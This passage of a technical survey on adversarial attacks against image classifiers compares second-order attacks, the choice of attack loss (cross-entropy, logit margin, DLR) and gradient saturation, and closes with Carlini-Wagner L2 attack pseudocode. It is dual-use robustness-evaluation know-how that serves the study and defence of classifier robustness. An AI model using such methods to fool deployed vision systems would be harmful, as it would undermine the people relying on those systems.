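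Here p is the vector of class probabilities and diag(p) is the diagonal matrix of these probabilities. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018), in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, proved that the Hessian of the cross-entropy with respect to the input has no negative eigenvalues and that its rank is at most the number of classes. The bound can be lowered by one, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the rank is at most 9. Each image has 3,072 values, so the cross-entropy has no curvature in at least 3,063 independent directions.

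This curvature shrinks as the softmax output becomes more certain. With two classes, the middle factor reduces to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at the decision boundary, 0.0099 when one class has a probability of 99%, and about 0.0001 at 99.99%. In a targeted attack on a confidently classified image, the loss still has a large gradient but is almost linear. In an untargeted attack that raises the loss of the correct class, the gradient shrinks too. Carlini and Wagner found that the L-BFGS attack failed on defensively distilled networks, whose softmax outputs are extremely certain.

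With two classes, the gradient and the only curved direction are parallel, so Newton's step points the same way as the gradient. Curvature affects only the step's length, and for the loss alone the step is too long. It lowers the margin by 1 divided by the probability of the target class. In the cat and dog example this is 8.4, although the margin is only 2. If the target had a probability of 0.001, the step would lower the margin by 1,000 when 6.9 would be enough.

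The distance term corrects this because its square adds a curvature of 2c in every direction, including those in which the loss has none. With c = 2, the first Newton step in the same example reaches a distance of 0.62 and the second reaches 0.498, close to the true minimum at 0.5. With ten classes, the Hessian of the whole objective differs from a multiple of the identity matrix in at most nine directions. On a quadratic function with such a Hessian, L-BFGS with exact line searches needs at most ten steps, regardless of the number of pixels. The targeted problem of 2013 is therefore well suited to L-BFGS within one polytope and away from the limits of the box.

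A real attack crosses many polytopes, and the gradient of the logits jumps at each wall between them. Because y is the change in the gradient over a whole step, the pairs that L-BFGS stores include these jumps, which the exact Hessian at a point does not. This extra information may be useful. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Second Order Optimization for Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability*, prefer large steps for a similar reason when they estimate curvature during training. But the gradient may change quite differently at the next wall, and then the stored pairs give a poor estimate of the curvature.

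Newton's step is also poorly suited to untargeted attacks that maximise a loss. The local model of the loss is a bowl that opens upwards, so the step −B⁻¹g leads down to its minimum. Reversing the sign makes the step climb, but its proportions are still wrong because B⁻¹ shrinks it in strongly curved directions, where the loss accelerates upwards.

Knowing the Hessian helps when maximising the loss, but inverting it, as Newton's method does, makes the step worse. For example, if the gradient is (1, 1), the curvatures are 9 and 1, and the step must have length 1, Newton's step lowers the modelled loss by 0.56, and the reverse step raises it by 1.65. A plain gradient step raises it by 3.91. The best step, which moves mostly along the strongly curved direction, raises it by 5.56.

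### Attacks that invert the Hessian

Yao and colleagues tested the reversed Newton step. They approximated B⁻¹g with an iterative solver, then either scaled it to a fixed L2 length or took its sign for an L∞ attack. The comparison attacks used g in the same two ways. The L2 limits were 2.8 on MNIST and 1.2 on CIFAR-10, and the L∞ limits were 0.1 and 0.02. The table shows accuracy after each attack, so lower figures mean stronger attacks.

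| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.32% | 79.46% |
| Gradient, L2 | 14.32% | 12.37% |
| Inverse Hessian times gradient, L2 | 33.21% | 22.93% |
| Gradient sign, L∞ | 60.37% | 15.25% |
| Sign of inverse Hessian times gradient, L∞ | 82.04% | 29.64% |

Yao and colleagues write that the second-order attack "looks well" on MNIST and is mostly weaker on CIFAR-10, but in their figures it is weaker on both. They suspect that the Hessian's low rank causes numerical trouble, since a matrix without full rank has no inverse. They also suggest that an attack should move toward the decision boundary instead of maximising the loss. The inverted step's wrong proportions would also produce these results.

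They also found that the curvature at an image is a poor predictor of a network's robustness. They trained one CIFAR-10 design with different batch sizes, the number of images per training step. On test images, the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian averaged 234.5 for the network trained with batches of 32 and 100.0 for the one trained with batches of 512, which also had a smaller gradient. Yet the batch-512 network was less robust, with an accuracy of 12.94% under a gradient-sign attack with ε = 0.02, against 31.23% for the batch-32 network.

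Qian, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Learning*, report much better results with the same product B⁻¹g. They approximate it by a combination of g, Bg, B²g and so on, computing each multiplication by B from the difference between two gradients. Setting the derivative of their quadratic model to zero gives −B⁻¹g, but they omit the minus sign, so in a ReLU network their step climbs where the correct formula would descend.

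The second-order attack was tested on CIFAR-10 networks under an L∞ limit of 8/255. It was compared with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and pulls the image back whenever it exceeds the limit, and with AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks. A ResNet-18 trained on PGD examples kept an accuracy of 42.86% under PGD, 40.59% under AutoAttack and 38.19% under the second-order attack. On a network defended instead by a curvature-based training penalty, AutoAttack was stronger than the second-order attack, leaving an accuracy of 19.66% compared with 35.45%.

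Qian and colleagues note that their attack needs fewer than 4 iterations, compared with 7 or 20 for PGD, but each of their iterations takes much more computation. At the accuracy they recommend, one iteration on CIFAR-10 combines 65 to 117 vectors, each requiring its own forward and backward pass through the network. Four iterations therefore require at least 260 gradients, compared with 20 for 20-step PGD. The number of vectors is also puzzling, because the exact Hessian of a ten-class ReLU network can supply only about ten independent ones. The rest probably come from rounding errors and from gradient differences taken across polytope walls. The experiment shows that an attack using more computation can beat one using less on some defences, but it doesn't show that curvature caused the improvement.

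### Curvature without inversion

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts avoid the inverse by maximising the quadratic model with the Frank-Wolfe method. Each step computes the model's gradient, g + Bv, at the current change v, finds the point within the budget furthest in that direction, and moves part of the way towards it. If B has no negative eigenvalues, no step can lower the model's value.

They compared three such steps with ten steps of PGD under L2 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Three steps take 4 forward and backward passes, and ten steps of PGD take 10. The quadratic attack was slightly stronger on networks with some form of robust training and much weaker on ordinary networks. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts attribute this to robust training smoothing the loss around each image, so that a quadratic model built at the image stays accurate throughout the budget.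 On an ordinary network, the model becomes inaccurate a short distance from the image. Their attack builds the model only once, while PGD computes a new gradient at each step.

*On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a second-order attack on networks that have undergone adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples. This training can make the loss so flat around an image that the gradient almost vanishes. The change in the loss then depends mainly on the quadratic term, so the loss rises fastest along the eigenvector of the Hessian with the largest eigenvalue. The attack approximates this eigenvector by the gradient at a point a small random distance from the image.

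They tested the second-order attack on MNIST networks with an L2 limit of 4.0. A network trained on L∞ adversarial examples from PGD had an accuracy of 92.8% under L2 PGD and 0.0% under the second-order attack. For a network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, the figures were 91.7% and 3.2%. Under L∞, the norm used in their training, the second-order attack reduced both networks' accuracy by only about one percentage point more than PGD did. The second-order attack had no advantage against ensemble training, which uses adversarial examples from several other networks. Accuracy there was 65.3% under PGD and 65.8% under the second-order attack.

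Curvature probably does not explain the collapse. To reduce the randomness, Li and colleagues average the gradient over many random points around the image. The Hessian contributes B times the random displacement at each point, and these contributions average to zero because opposite displacements are equally likely. This leaves the gradient of a blurred version of the loss, which can have a slope where the original is flat. The result is strong evidence that L2 PGD had overestimated the robustness of these two networks, but weak evidence for second-order attacks. Li and colleagues did not see the effect on CIFAR-10.

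Recent work uses curvature more sparingly. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) treats the Hessian as too computationally demanding for large problems and estimates a single number instead. It addresses fast adversarial training, which attacks each training image with only one gradient-sign step. Such training can fail suddenly, leaving a network that resists the single step but has almost zero accuracy under PGD. SORA compares the slope of the loss along the sign direction before and after the step. For example, if the slope falls to 80% of its original value and keeps falling at the same rate, it will reach zero at five times the step length. SORA uses this distance, up to a maximum, as the limit for the random steps in the next batch. The estimate applies the secant equation in one dimension and takes almost no extra computation, because training computes both gradients anyway.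 In the paper's experiments, SORA consistently prevented the failure.

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) uses the Hessian only for analysis. Its attack uses only the labels that a network returns, and on average its intermediate examples lie in regions of higher curvature than those of a competing attack. Curvature here is the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian of the loss, which is meant to show how sharply the decision boundary bends. In a ReLU network, however, this eigenvalue can be positive even where the boundary is flat, as it is within a polytope, because the softmax function still gives the loss positive curvature there.

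### Curvature and minimal distortion

The attacks above are designed to raise a loss while keeping the perturbation within a set limit. There is less evidence on how curvature affects attacks that minimize the perturbation, but two comparisons come close to isolating its effect.

The first comes from *Trust Region Based Adversarial Attack on Neural Networks* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2018). A trust-region method builds a local model, takes the best step within a small radius, and compares the predicted change with the real one. The radius grows for the next step if the prediction was good and shrinks if it was poor. Here the local model describes the logit margin instead of the cross-entropy. In a ReLU network the margin's Hessian is zero almost everywhere, so the quadratic term vanishes and the attack becomes first-order. This first-order version found perturbations about as small as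 those of the Carlini-Wagner attack in far less time.

Yao and colleagues replaced ReLU with Swish, a smooth activation function, in two CIFAR-10 networks so that the quadratic term would have an effect. They fixed the radius and ran the attack with and without the Hessian. On a version of AlexNet, accuracy after three steps was 12.45% without the Hessian and 10.73% with it. After ten steps it was 0.46% without and 0.44% with. On a fully connected network, the Hessian made the attack slightly worse after one step, when accuracy was 47.63% without it and 47.84% with it, but slightly better after ten, when accuracy was 0.27% without and 0.20% with. Using the Hessian saved a fraction of a step, and each step took much more computation because the quadratic problem has no closed-form solution.

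The second comparison comes from Zhang and colleagues, who make full BFGS practical by changing only a few pixels. An attribution method first ranks the pixel values of an image by their influence on its label, and BFGS then optimises the top 20 to 1,000 of them. They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on the same pixels, also for 200 iterations. One version of their attack used the Carlini-Wagner loss too, so it differed from the Carlini-Wagner attack mainly in using BFGS instead of Adam, a first-order optimiser.

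With 20 pixel values on a CIFAR-10 ResNet, BFGS succeeded on 59.58% of images with an average L2 distortion of 0.80, and Adam succeeded on 55.46% with 0.50. With 100 pixel values, BFGS succeeded on 97.98% with an average distortion of 1.13, and Adam on 98.54% with 0.58. On an ImageNet ResNet with 1,000 values, BFGS succeeded less often than Adam (83.87% against 96.17%) and had a higher average distortion (2.69 against 1.86). BFGS with cross-entropy reached 97.60% there, but its average distortion was 12.75, and it took about four times as long as Adam.

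Zhang and colleagues concede that their changes are large. They fixed the penalty constant at 1,000 rather than searching for the best value, so neither optimiser was really set up to find the minimum distortion. But the two were given almost the same task, and in these three comparisons the one with curvature estimates found changes that were about 45% to 95% longer. On a loss full of kinks, a more detailed local model seems to help less than taking many steps that each need little computation. The very different results with the two losses also suggest that the choice of loss matters more than the order of the optimiser.

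Apart from speed, another advantage of quasi-Newton methods is that they can be combined with explicit constraints. Liang and colleagues adapted PyGRANSO, a general solver that does this with BFGS, to the minimal-distortion problem. It keeps the label condition as a constraint, which avoids the original attack's search for a penalty constant, and it accepts almost any distance measure that has a gradient. It stops when the constraints hold and the point is nearly stationary, each to within a chosen tolerance. Its results under L1, L2 and L∞ were comparable to those of AutoAttack.

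Most attacks stop after a fixed number of iterations. When Liang and colleagues ran two of AutoAttack's components for longer on 88 CIFAR-10 images and 85 ImageNet images, many of the best results came after the default stopping point, and the number of iterations needed varied widely from image to image. A test for stationarity can detect that an attack stopped too early, but not that it settled in the wrong local minimum.

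## The logit-margin objective and gradient saturation

Carlini and Wagner kept the plan of the L-BFGS attack, which adds a penalty to the distance, but replaced cross-entropy with a difference of logits. For a target label t and an altered image x′, the penalty is:

f(x′) = max(maxᵢ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, 0)

The inner maximum is the largest logit among all classes i other than t. The penalty is the amount by which it exceeds the target's logit, and is zero once the target's logit is the largest.

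The usual argument for the logit-margin objective is that it avoids gradient saturation, in which the gradient shrinks towards zero when the softmax assigns nearly all the probability to one class. However, saturation does not affect every version of cross-entropy, and it explains only part of Carlini and Wagner's results.

### The size of each gradient

An untargeted attack raises the cross-entropy of the correct class y, which is ln Σe^Zᵢ − Z_y. Its gradient with respect to the image is:

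Σ pᵢ (∇Zᵢ − ∇Z_y), summed over i ≠ y

The weights pᵢ add up to 1 − p_y, so the gradient shrinks toward zero as the network becomes certain. With two classes and margin m, this sum is 1/(1 + eᵐ), or about 2 × 10⁻⁹ when m = 20.

A targeted attack lowers the cross-entropy of the target class t, ln Σᵢ e^Zᵢ − Zₜ. The gradient of this loss is Σ_{i≠t} pᵢ(∇Zᵢ − ∇Zₜ), and its weights pᵢ add up to 1 − pₜ. At the start of an attack pₜ is close to zero, so the weights add up to nearly 1 and the gradient is not saturated. The gradient of the logit margin is ∇Zⱼ − ∇Zₜ, where j is the non-target class with the largest logit, and it is not scaled by any probability.

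An attacker could also optimize the probability pₜ directly. With two classes, its gradient contains the factor pₜ(1 − pₜ), which is tiny at the start of the attack. The table compares the four objectives, taking the gradient of the logit margin as 1.

| Lead of the original class | Untargeted cross-entropy | Targeted cross-entropy | Target probability | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 1 |
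| 10 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.00 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.00 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 |

A small gradient still points in a useful direction, so its size doesn't matter to an attack that takes its sign or rescales it to a fixed length. Rounding, however, can destroy that direction. In single precision (32-bit), a probability above about 1 − 3 × 10⁻⁸ rounds to exactly 1, which happens at a margin of about 17 with two classes. Software that computes the correct class's part of the gradient as p_y − 1 then gets zero for it. The other classes' parts stay nonzero until their probabilities are too small to store, at a margin of roughly 90 to 100, after which the whole gradient is zero.

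Targeted cross-entropy can fail too, but mainly because of how the software computes it. If a program computes the softmax first and the target's probability rounds to zero, the logarithm is infinite and its derivative is useless. Programs often add a small constant inside the logarithm to prevent this, which makes the gradient zero instead. Computing ln Σe^Zᵢ − Zₜ directly from the logits, with the largest logit subtracted first, avoids both problems.

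### Seven objectives on MNIST

Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalties on 1,000 random MNIST instances. For each penalty, they searched over the constant c in 20 steps and ran Adam for 10,000 iterations at each value. The figures below are for randomly chosen targets and a change of variables that keeps the pixels in range. In the formulas, p is a probability, a superscript plus sign means negative values become zero, and softplus(a) is ln(1 + eᵃ), a smooth version of that cut-off.

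| Objective | Formula | Average L2 distortion | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | cross-entropy of t, minus 1 | 4.35 | 100% |
| f2 | (maxᵢ pᵢ − pₜ)⁺ | 3.22 | 44% |
| f3 | softplus(maxᵢ pᵢ − pₜ) − ln 2 | 3.47 | 44% |
| f4 | (0.5 − pₜ)⁺ | 4.03 | 55% |
| f5 | −ln(2pₜ) | 3.58 | 100% |
| f6 | (maxᵢ Zᵢ − Zₜ)⁺ | 3.47 | 100% |
| f7 | softplus(maxᵢ Zᵢ − Zₜ) − ln 2 | 3.53 | 100% |

The paper's printed formulas for f1 and f5 contain errors, so the table gives the forms that were probably intended. The printed f1 is 1 minus the cross-entropy, so minimising it would drive the image away from the target. The printed f5 is −log(2pₜ − 2), which is undefined because 2pₜ − 2 is never positive.

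The averages for f2, f3 and f4 cover successful attacks only. The lower average for f2 (3.22, against 3.47 for the logit margin) therefore does not show that f2 is better, because it leaves out more than half of the instances, probably the harder ones. With the hardest target for each image, the success rate of f2 drops to 18% and its average falls to 2.93. The logit margin still succeeds every time, and its average rises to 6.03.

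Carlini and Wagner's seven objectives differ more in how reliably they succeed than in average distortion. The four that use logits or the logarithm of a probability always succeeded, but f2 to f4, which use raw probabilities, often failed. Cross-entropy, which Carlini and Wagner call the worst-performing objective, had the largest average distortion of the four that always succeeded, about 25% above the logit margin.

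The reason cross-entropy needed 25% more distance is less clear. Saturation cannot be the reason, since targeted cross-entropy starts with a full gradient. The lack of a cut-off at the boundary doesn't explain it either, because f7 has none and averaged 3.53. Up to a constant, f7 is cross-entropy with only the strongest rival included. The other rivals don't explain the difference, because the corrected f5 includes them all and averaged 3.58. It differs from f1, the cross-entropy objective, only by a constant, so the two have the same gradient, yet f1 averaged 4.35. Something that the formulas do not show must separate them, such as a cut-off at zero in the code for f5 or rounding in the code for f1. The experiment is strong evidence against penalties on raw probabilities but much weaker evidence against cross-entropy.

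### Why a probability needs a huge constant

Carlini and Wagner attribute the differences to the balance between the two terms of the objective. The value of c is fixed for the whole search. If the penalty's gradient is tiny at the original image, c must be huge for the search to start changing the image. The gradient grows enormously as the image approaches the target class, and the same c then makes the search greedily lower the penalty and ignore the distance.

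Carlini and Wagner checked this on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10. Along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example, the target's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The target's probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. The average gradient was 2⁻²⁰, about one millionth, around the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. The constants they needed for f4 averaged 10⁶.

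Carlini and Wagner attribute the two gradient figures to f1 and write that its gradient is identical to that of the target's probability, but this describes f4. The f1 objective uses cross-entropy, and the gradient of −ln pₜ is −∇pₜ/pₜ. Dividing by pₜ removes the factor that makes ∇pₜ so small. Their explanation therefore fits f4 and extends to f2 and f3, which also use probabilities, but it does not fit f1. The success rates are consistent with this, at 100% for f1 and 55% for f4.

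A linear example shows how badly f4 behaves. Suppose that the original class leads the target by 14 logits and that this lead shrinks by 4 per unit of distance. The boundary is then 3.5 away, and the target's initial probability is about 8 × 10⁻⁷. If the objective is the squared distance plus c times f4, c = 25 is enough to put the global minimum on the boundary. Gradient descent doesn't reach it, because it settles in a local minimum very close to the original image. That local minimum disappears only when c exceeds about 55,000, at which point the penalty's gradient just before the boundary is nearly 8,000 times that of the distance term.

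### An exact penalty

The logit margin has a different advantage, which is easiest to see in a linear classifier. The boundary is again at a distance of m/‖w‖, where m is now the rival's lead over the target and w the gradient of that lead. For a move of length d straight towards it, the attacker minimises:

d² + c · (m − ‖w‖d)⁺

Before the boundary, the slope of this objective is 2d − c‖w‖. Beyond it the penalty is zero and the slope is 2d, so any further movement only adds distance. The minimum lies on the boundary as soon as the slope just before it is zero or negative, which requires:

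c ≥ 2m/‖w‖²

Every larger c gives the same answer. In optimisation theory, such a penalty is called exact because a finite constant is enough to recover the solution of the original constrained problem.

For cross-entropy with two classes, the penalty is ln(1 + e^(m − ‖w‖d)). Its pull on the boundary is c‖w‖/2, since both classes have a probability of one half there. Setting this equal to 2d gives:

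c = 4m/‖w‖²

Only this value of c puts the minimum on the boundary. A smaller c leaves the image short of the boundary, and a larger c pushes it past, because the penalty keeps falling as confidence rises.

In the earlier cat and dog example, m is 2 and ‖w‖ is 4, so the true distance to the boundary is 0.5. The constant here multiplies the penalty instead of the distance, so it is the reciprocal of the c in the L-BFGS attack. The table gives the distance at which each objective is smallest.

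| c | Logit margin with cut-off | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.19 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.69 |

A thorough search over c finds 0.5 with either loss. The cut-off mainly makes the attack tolerant of a poor choice of c, though only partly so on a real network. When Carlini and Wagner ran f6 on MNIST with constants from 0.01 to 100, the attack rarely succeeded below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, but the distances grew, whereas in the linear case they would have stayed the same. A large c leaves the minimum at the boundary but makes the first steps greedy, and on a curved landscape these can lead to a different, more distant part of the boundary.

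With three or more classes, even an attack that maximises cross-entropy perfectly can miss an adversarial example within its budget, because the loss depends on every rival class. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example with two pixels and the logits −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. At the point (0, −1) the logits are 1, 0 and 0, so the model predicts the first class. The attacker may move by an L2 distance of 0.8, and the nearest error is 0.71 away. Raising x₁ raises the third logit and lowers the second by the same amount. Cross-entropy depends on both, and its maximum within the budget is at (0, −0.2), where the logits are 0.2, 0 and 0 and the label is unchanged. The logit margin depends only on the larger rival logit, and its best point is about (0.57, −0.43), where the third class beats the first by 0.57 to 0.43.

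### Dependence on the scale of the logits

A weakness of the logit margin is that multiplying all the logits by the same positive number multiplies the margin and its gradient by that number, even though no label changes. In the linear example, making the logits ten times as large lowers the smallest sufficient c from 0.25 to 0.025. A search over c can adjust for this, but an attack with a fixed c or a fixed step size cannot, unless it also normalises the gradient.

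Cross-entropy is more sensitive to the scale of the logits, because scaling them up causes saturation. Croce and Hein (2020) showed this in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* by running 100 steps of PGD on the untargeted cross-entropy of a defended CIFAR-10 network, under an L∞ limit of 0.031. Almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and the attack had almost no effect. Dividing the logits by a constant of up to 1,000 before computing the loss gave a much more accurate estimate of the network's robustness.

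In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) later ran 100 steps of PGD with each of several losses on what appears to be the same network. Its accuracy was 81.30% on clean images, 79.12% under the cross-entropy attack and 40.07% under the logit-margin attack. Testing with cross-entropy alone would have overstated the network's robustness by about a factor of two.

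Networks trained without any defence also saturate. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) found that many of the images that survived an attack on such networks had a cross-entropy below 10⁻⁸, which with two classes means a margin above 18. They attribute these margins to large weights, since multiplying a layer's weights by a constant also multiplies the differences between its outputs.

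They tried two remedies. One divides the logits by a constant, as Croce and Hein did. The other replaces the correct label in the loss with the second most likely class and lowers that class's cross-entropy, which restores a full-sized gradient. Changing the label generally worked better. The table shows accuracy with an L∞ limit of 4/255 before and after they applied this remedy to the surviving images.

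| Network | Gradient sign | With the remedy | PGD | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CIFAR-10 network | 19.50% | 10.79% | 2.55% | 1.68% |
| Same, with batch normalisation | 28.66% | 9.93% | 6.26% | 0.10% |
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-10 | 21.90% | 11.34% | 0.02% | 0% |
| Wide residual network, TinyImageNet | 19.78% | 3.36% | 2.02% | 0.40% |

The gains for gradient sign are overstated because the remedy makes a second attempt on each image that survives the first. For PGD, Lee and Chandrakasan gave the original attack extra random starts to even out the number of attempts, and the improvement persisted. Weight decay reduced the problem. On the small network, the remedy lowered accuracy under gradient sign by 8.71 percentage points without weight decay and 4.48 points with it.

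Two-class networks isolate the effect of rounding because their cross-entropy and logit-margin gradients are exactly parallel. An attack that uses only the sign of the gradient should therefore take the same steps with either loss, unless one gradient rounds to zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports such zero gradients in classifiers that separate marked from unmarked ballots, and overcomes them by switching to a plain difference of logits.

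Removing the limit on perturbation size gives a simple test for this failure. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) attacked several models with cross-entropy under an L∞ limit of 255/255, which allows the attacker to replace the image with any other. No classifier that uses more than one label can be robust under this limit, but on one model the attack still left some images correctly classified after extensive tuning. The attack had therefore failed, and the study switched its loss to the difference of logits.

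### Choosing the scale automatically

Dividing the logits by a large constant has the drawback of flattening the probabilities, so cross-entropy gives more weight to unlikely rivals. For the cat image with logits 4, 2 and 1, dog has 2.7 times the weight of fox, but only 1.1 times after division by 10. With a very large divisor, the gradient points towards the average of all the rivals.

MIFPE, an earlier loss by Yu and Xu, divides each image's logits at every step by the current gap between the two largest, which it treats as a constant when computing the gradient. The gap after division is always 1, so with two classes the factor 1 − p is always 0.27. Yu and colleagues (2025) instead look for the gap that makes the gradient largest compared with rounding errors. With two classes this gap is about 1.28, but the gradient there is only about 4% larger than at 1. As this small difference would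 suggest, they measured only small improvements over MIFPE, usually below 0.2 percentage points.

The analysis assumes that rounding can add an absolute error of up to 2⁻²³ in single precision. This is reasonable for p_y − 1, which subtracts two nearly equal numbers, but too pessimistic for the rival classes' probabilities, because small floating-point numbers have about the same relative precision as large ones until they underflow.

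### The difference-of-logits ratio

Croce and Hein proposed a loss that does not depend on the scale at all. They divide the logit margin by another difference of logits:

DLR = −(Z_y − maxᵢ Zᵢ)/(Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎), with i ≠ y

Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Adding a constant to every logit or multiplying every logit by a positive number leaves the ratio unchanged. The ratio is between −1 and 0 when the label is correct and positive when it is wrong. For the cat image it is −2/3, whether the logits are 4, 2 and 1 or 400, 200 and 100.

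The denominator also changes the direction of the gradient. For the cat image, the gradient is proportional to ∇Z_dog − ⅓∇Z_cat − ⅔∇Z_fox. Following it raises the dog logit and lowers the fox logit more strongly than the cat logit. Croce and Hein intend this, because it lets the second-highest logit reach the highest while the third stays below. But in the earlier linear example the nearest error was fox, the class this gradient suppresses most. The plain margin also favors dog, but it doesn't push the fox logit down.

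Attacking several targets in turn protects against this mistake. Croce and Hein's targeted version has Z_y − Zₜ in the numerator and replaces Z₍₃₎ with the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits. They used it to target each of the nine most likely wrong classes and compared it with five random restarts of the untargeted version. The targeted version was stronger on 35 of 36 networks across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar images in 100 classes) and ImageNet. The ratio needs at least three classes and its targeted form at least four, so *Busting the Paper Ballot* uses only the numerator.

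Croce and Hein used Auto-PGD, their version of PGD that sets its own step size, to test the three losses on 43 networks trained for robustness under L∞. Average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the logit margin and 48.53% with the ratio. The ratio's main advantage was that its failures were smaller. On individual networks the margin was up to 21 percentage points worse than the ratio and never more than 5 points better. Cross-entropy had by far the largest single failure, on a network that kept 89.48% accuracy under it but only 0.49% under the untargeted ratio.

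The ratio's lead over the margin in these tests is more likely due to the changed gradient direction than to the ratio's independence of scale. Scale independence can't be the main cause because PGD under L∞ uses only the sign of the gradient, and multiplying the logits by a constant doesn't change that sign unless the numbers become too large or too small to store.

### When one logit dominates

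The margin's gradient can also point an attack in the wrong direction, even when scale is not a problem. This gradient is the sum of two parts, one that raises the rival's logit and one that lowers the correct class's. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes what happens when the parts point in opposite directions and one is much larger. In its one-dimensional example, an attacker at 0 may move up to 2 in either direction. The correct class's logit falls steeply to the right, so the margin's gradient points toward +2, where the label is still correct. The rival's logit rises to the left, and the only errors are near −2.

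They found the same pattern in real defences. On four CIFAR-10 networks with strongly imbalanced gradients, raising only the rival's logit was a stronger attack than using the full margin. On a network with standard adversarial training it was weaker, as expected of a loss that uses only half the information. They identify label smoothing, which trains a network towards less than full certainty, as a major cause of the imbalance.

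Their remedy first works on one of the margin's two parts, alternating between them from one restart to the next, and then switches to the full margin. It lowered the robust accuracy of 6 of 17 defences by more than 2 percentage points compared with the best single attack they had tried before. In these cases, the gradient leads to a poor local optimum, even though it is neither tiny nor wrong at the starting point. Temporarily changing the loss gives the attack another place to start from.

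### Recent comparisons

*HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence for minimal-distortion attacks. It tested an existing minimum-norm attack with cross-entropy, the logit margin and the ratio as the loss, tuning the optimiser's settings for each network. The ratio gave the smallest median distance on all nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, but the plain margin did best on two of the three ImageNet networks.

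Most of the differences are tiny. On the three CIFAR-10 networks where the margin was among the best three configurations, its median distance was less than 1% above the ratio's. Mura and colleagues credit the ratio's success to its independence of scale, but their attack also uses only the gradient's sign. They measured only L∞ distances.

A loss that failed for Carlini and Wagner has since done very well under a fixed budget. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) maximise the largest wrong-class probability minus the correct-class probability, which is the untargeted form of f2. They tested it with PGD on 29 of the most robust published networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and it was stronger than cross-entropy, the logit margin and the ratio on every network. Its advantage over the best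 of those three was small on CIFAR-10 and averaged 1.22 percentage points on ImageNet. The logit margin beat cross-entropy on 26 of the 29 networks.

Different conditions explain the reversal. A fixed-budget attack has no distance term, so it needs no constant to balance a gradient that grows a millionfold, and taking the sign makes the gradient's size irrelevant. Adversarially trained networks also tend to be less certain than the ones Carlini and Wagner attacked, and without saturation the probabilities become useful. Xie and colleagues show that the logit margin is the sum of the untargeted cross-entropy and the logarithm of the best rival's probability. Their loss weights the gradients of these two terms by p_y and the rival's probability, respectively. Far from the boundary, it depends on all the classes, but its gradient's direction approaches that of the margin as the two leading probabilities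 become equal.

Yu and colleagues' results also suggest that the scale of the logits was a larger problem than cross-entropy itself. Their rescaled cross-entropy was stronger than the logit margin in 29 of 30 combinations of network and distortion limit. Ordinary cross-entropy was weaker than the margin on 12 of 15 CIFAR-10 networks under L∞, but slightly stronger on all five MNIST networks.

The choice of loss matters much less under L2, at least for networks that resist attack. Croce and Hein call the differences between the three losses marginal in that setting. Yu and colleagues attacked five CIFAR-10 networks with an L2 limit of 0.5. The margin loss was stronger than cross-entropy on three networks and weaker on two, always by less than one percentage point.

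## The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack step by step

The attack of Carlini and Wagner adds the squared L2 distortion to the logit margin and minimises the sum with an ordinary gradient method. It does not adjust the pixels directly. Instead it adjusts a variable w, which has one entry per pixel value and no limits, and computes the image from it:

x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so x′ always stays between 0 and 1. For a target label t, the attack solves:

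minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′)
with f(x′) = max(maxᵢ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ), i ≠ t

When the confidence κ is zero, f is the logit margin, cut off at the decision boundary. A larger κ requires a more confident misclassification, which helps the adversarial example transfer to other models. An untargeted attack replaces the difference in f with Z(x′)_y − max_{i≠y} Z(x′)ᵢ, where y is the correct label.

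The procedure below combines the steps in the paper with the settings in Carlini's *l2_attack.py* (2016), a program for the attack.

```
low = 0;  high = unknown;  c = 0.001;  best = none

repeat 9 times:
    w = arctanh(2x − 1)            (start at the original image)
    reset Adam
    repeat 10,000 times:
        x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)
        if C(x′) = t and x′ is closer to x than best:  best = x′
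        loss = ‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′)
        w = w after one Adam step to lower the loss
    if any x′ for this c had label t:
        high = c;  c = (low + high) / 2
    otherwise:
        low = c
        c = 10c if high is unknown, else (low + high) / 2

repeat the search from random points near x
round best to the 256 pixel levels
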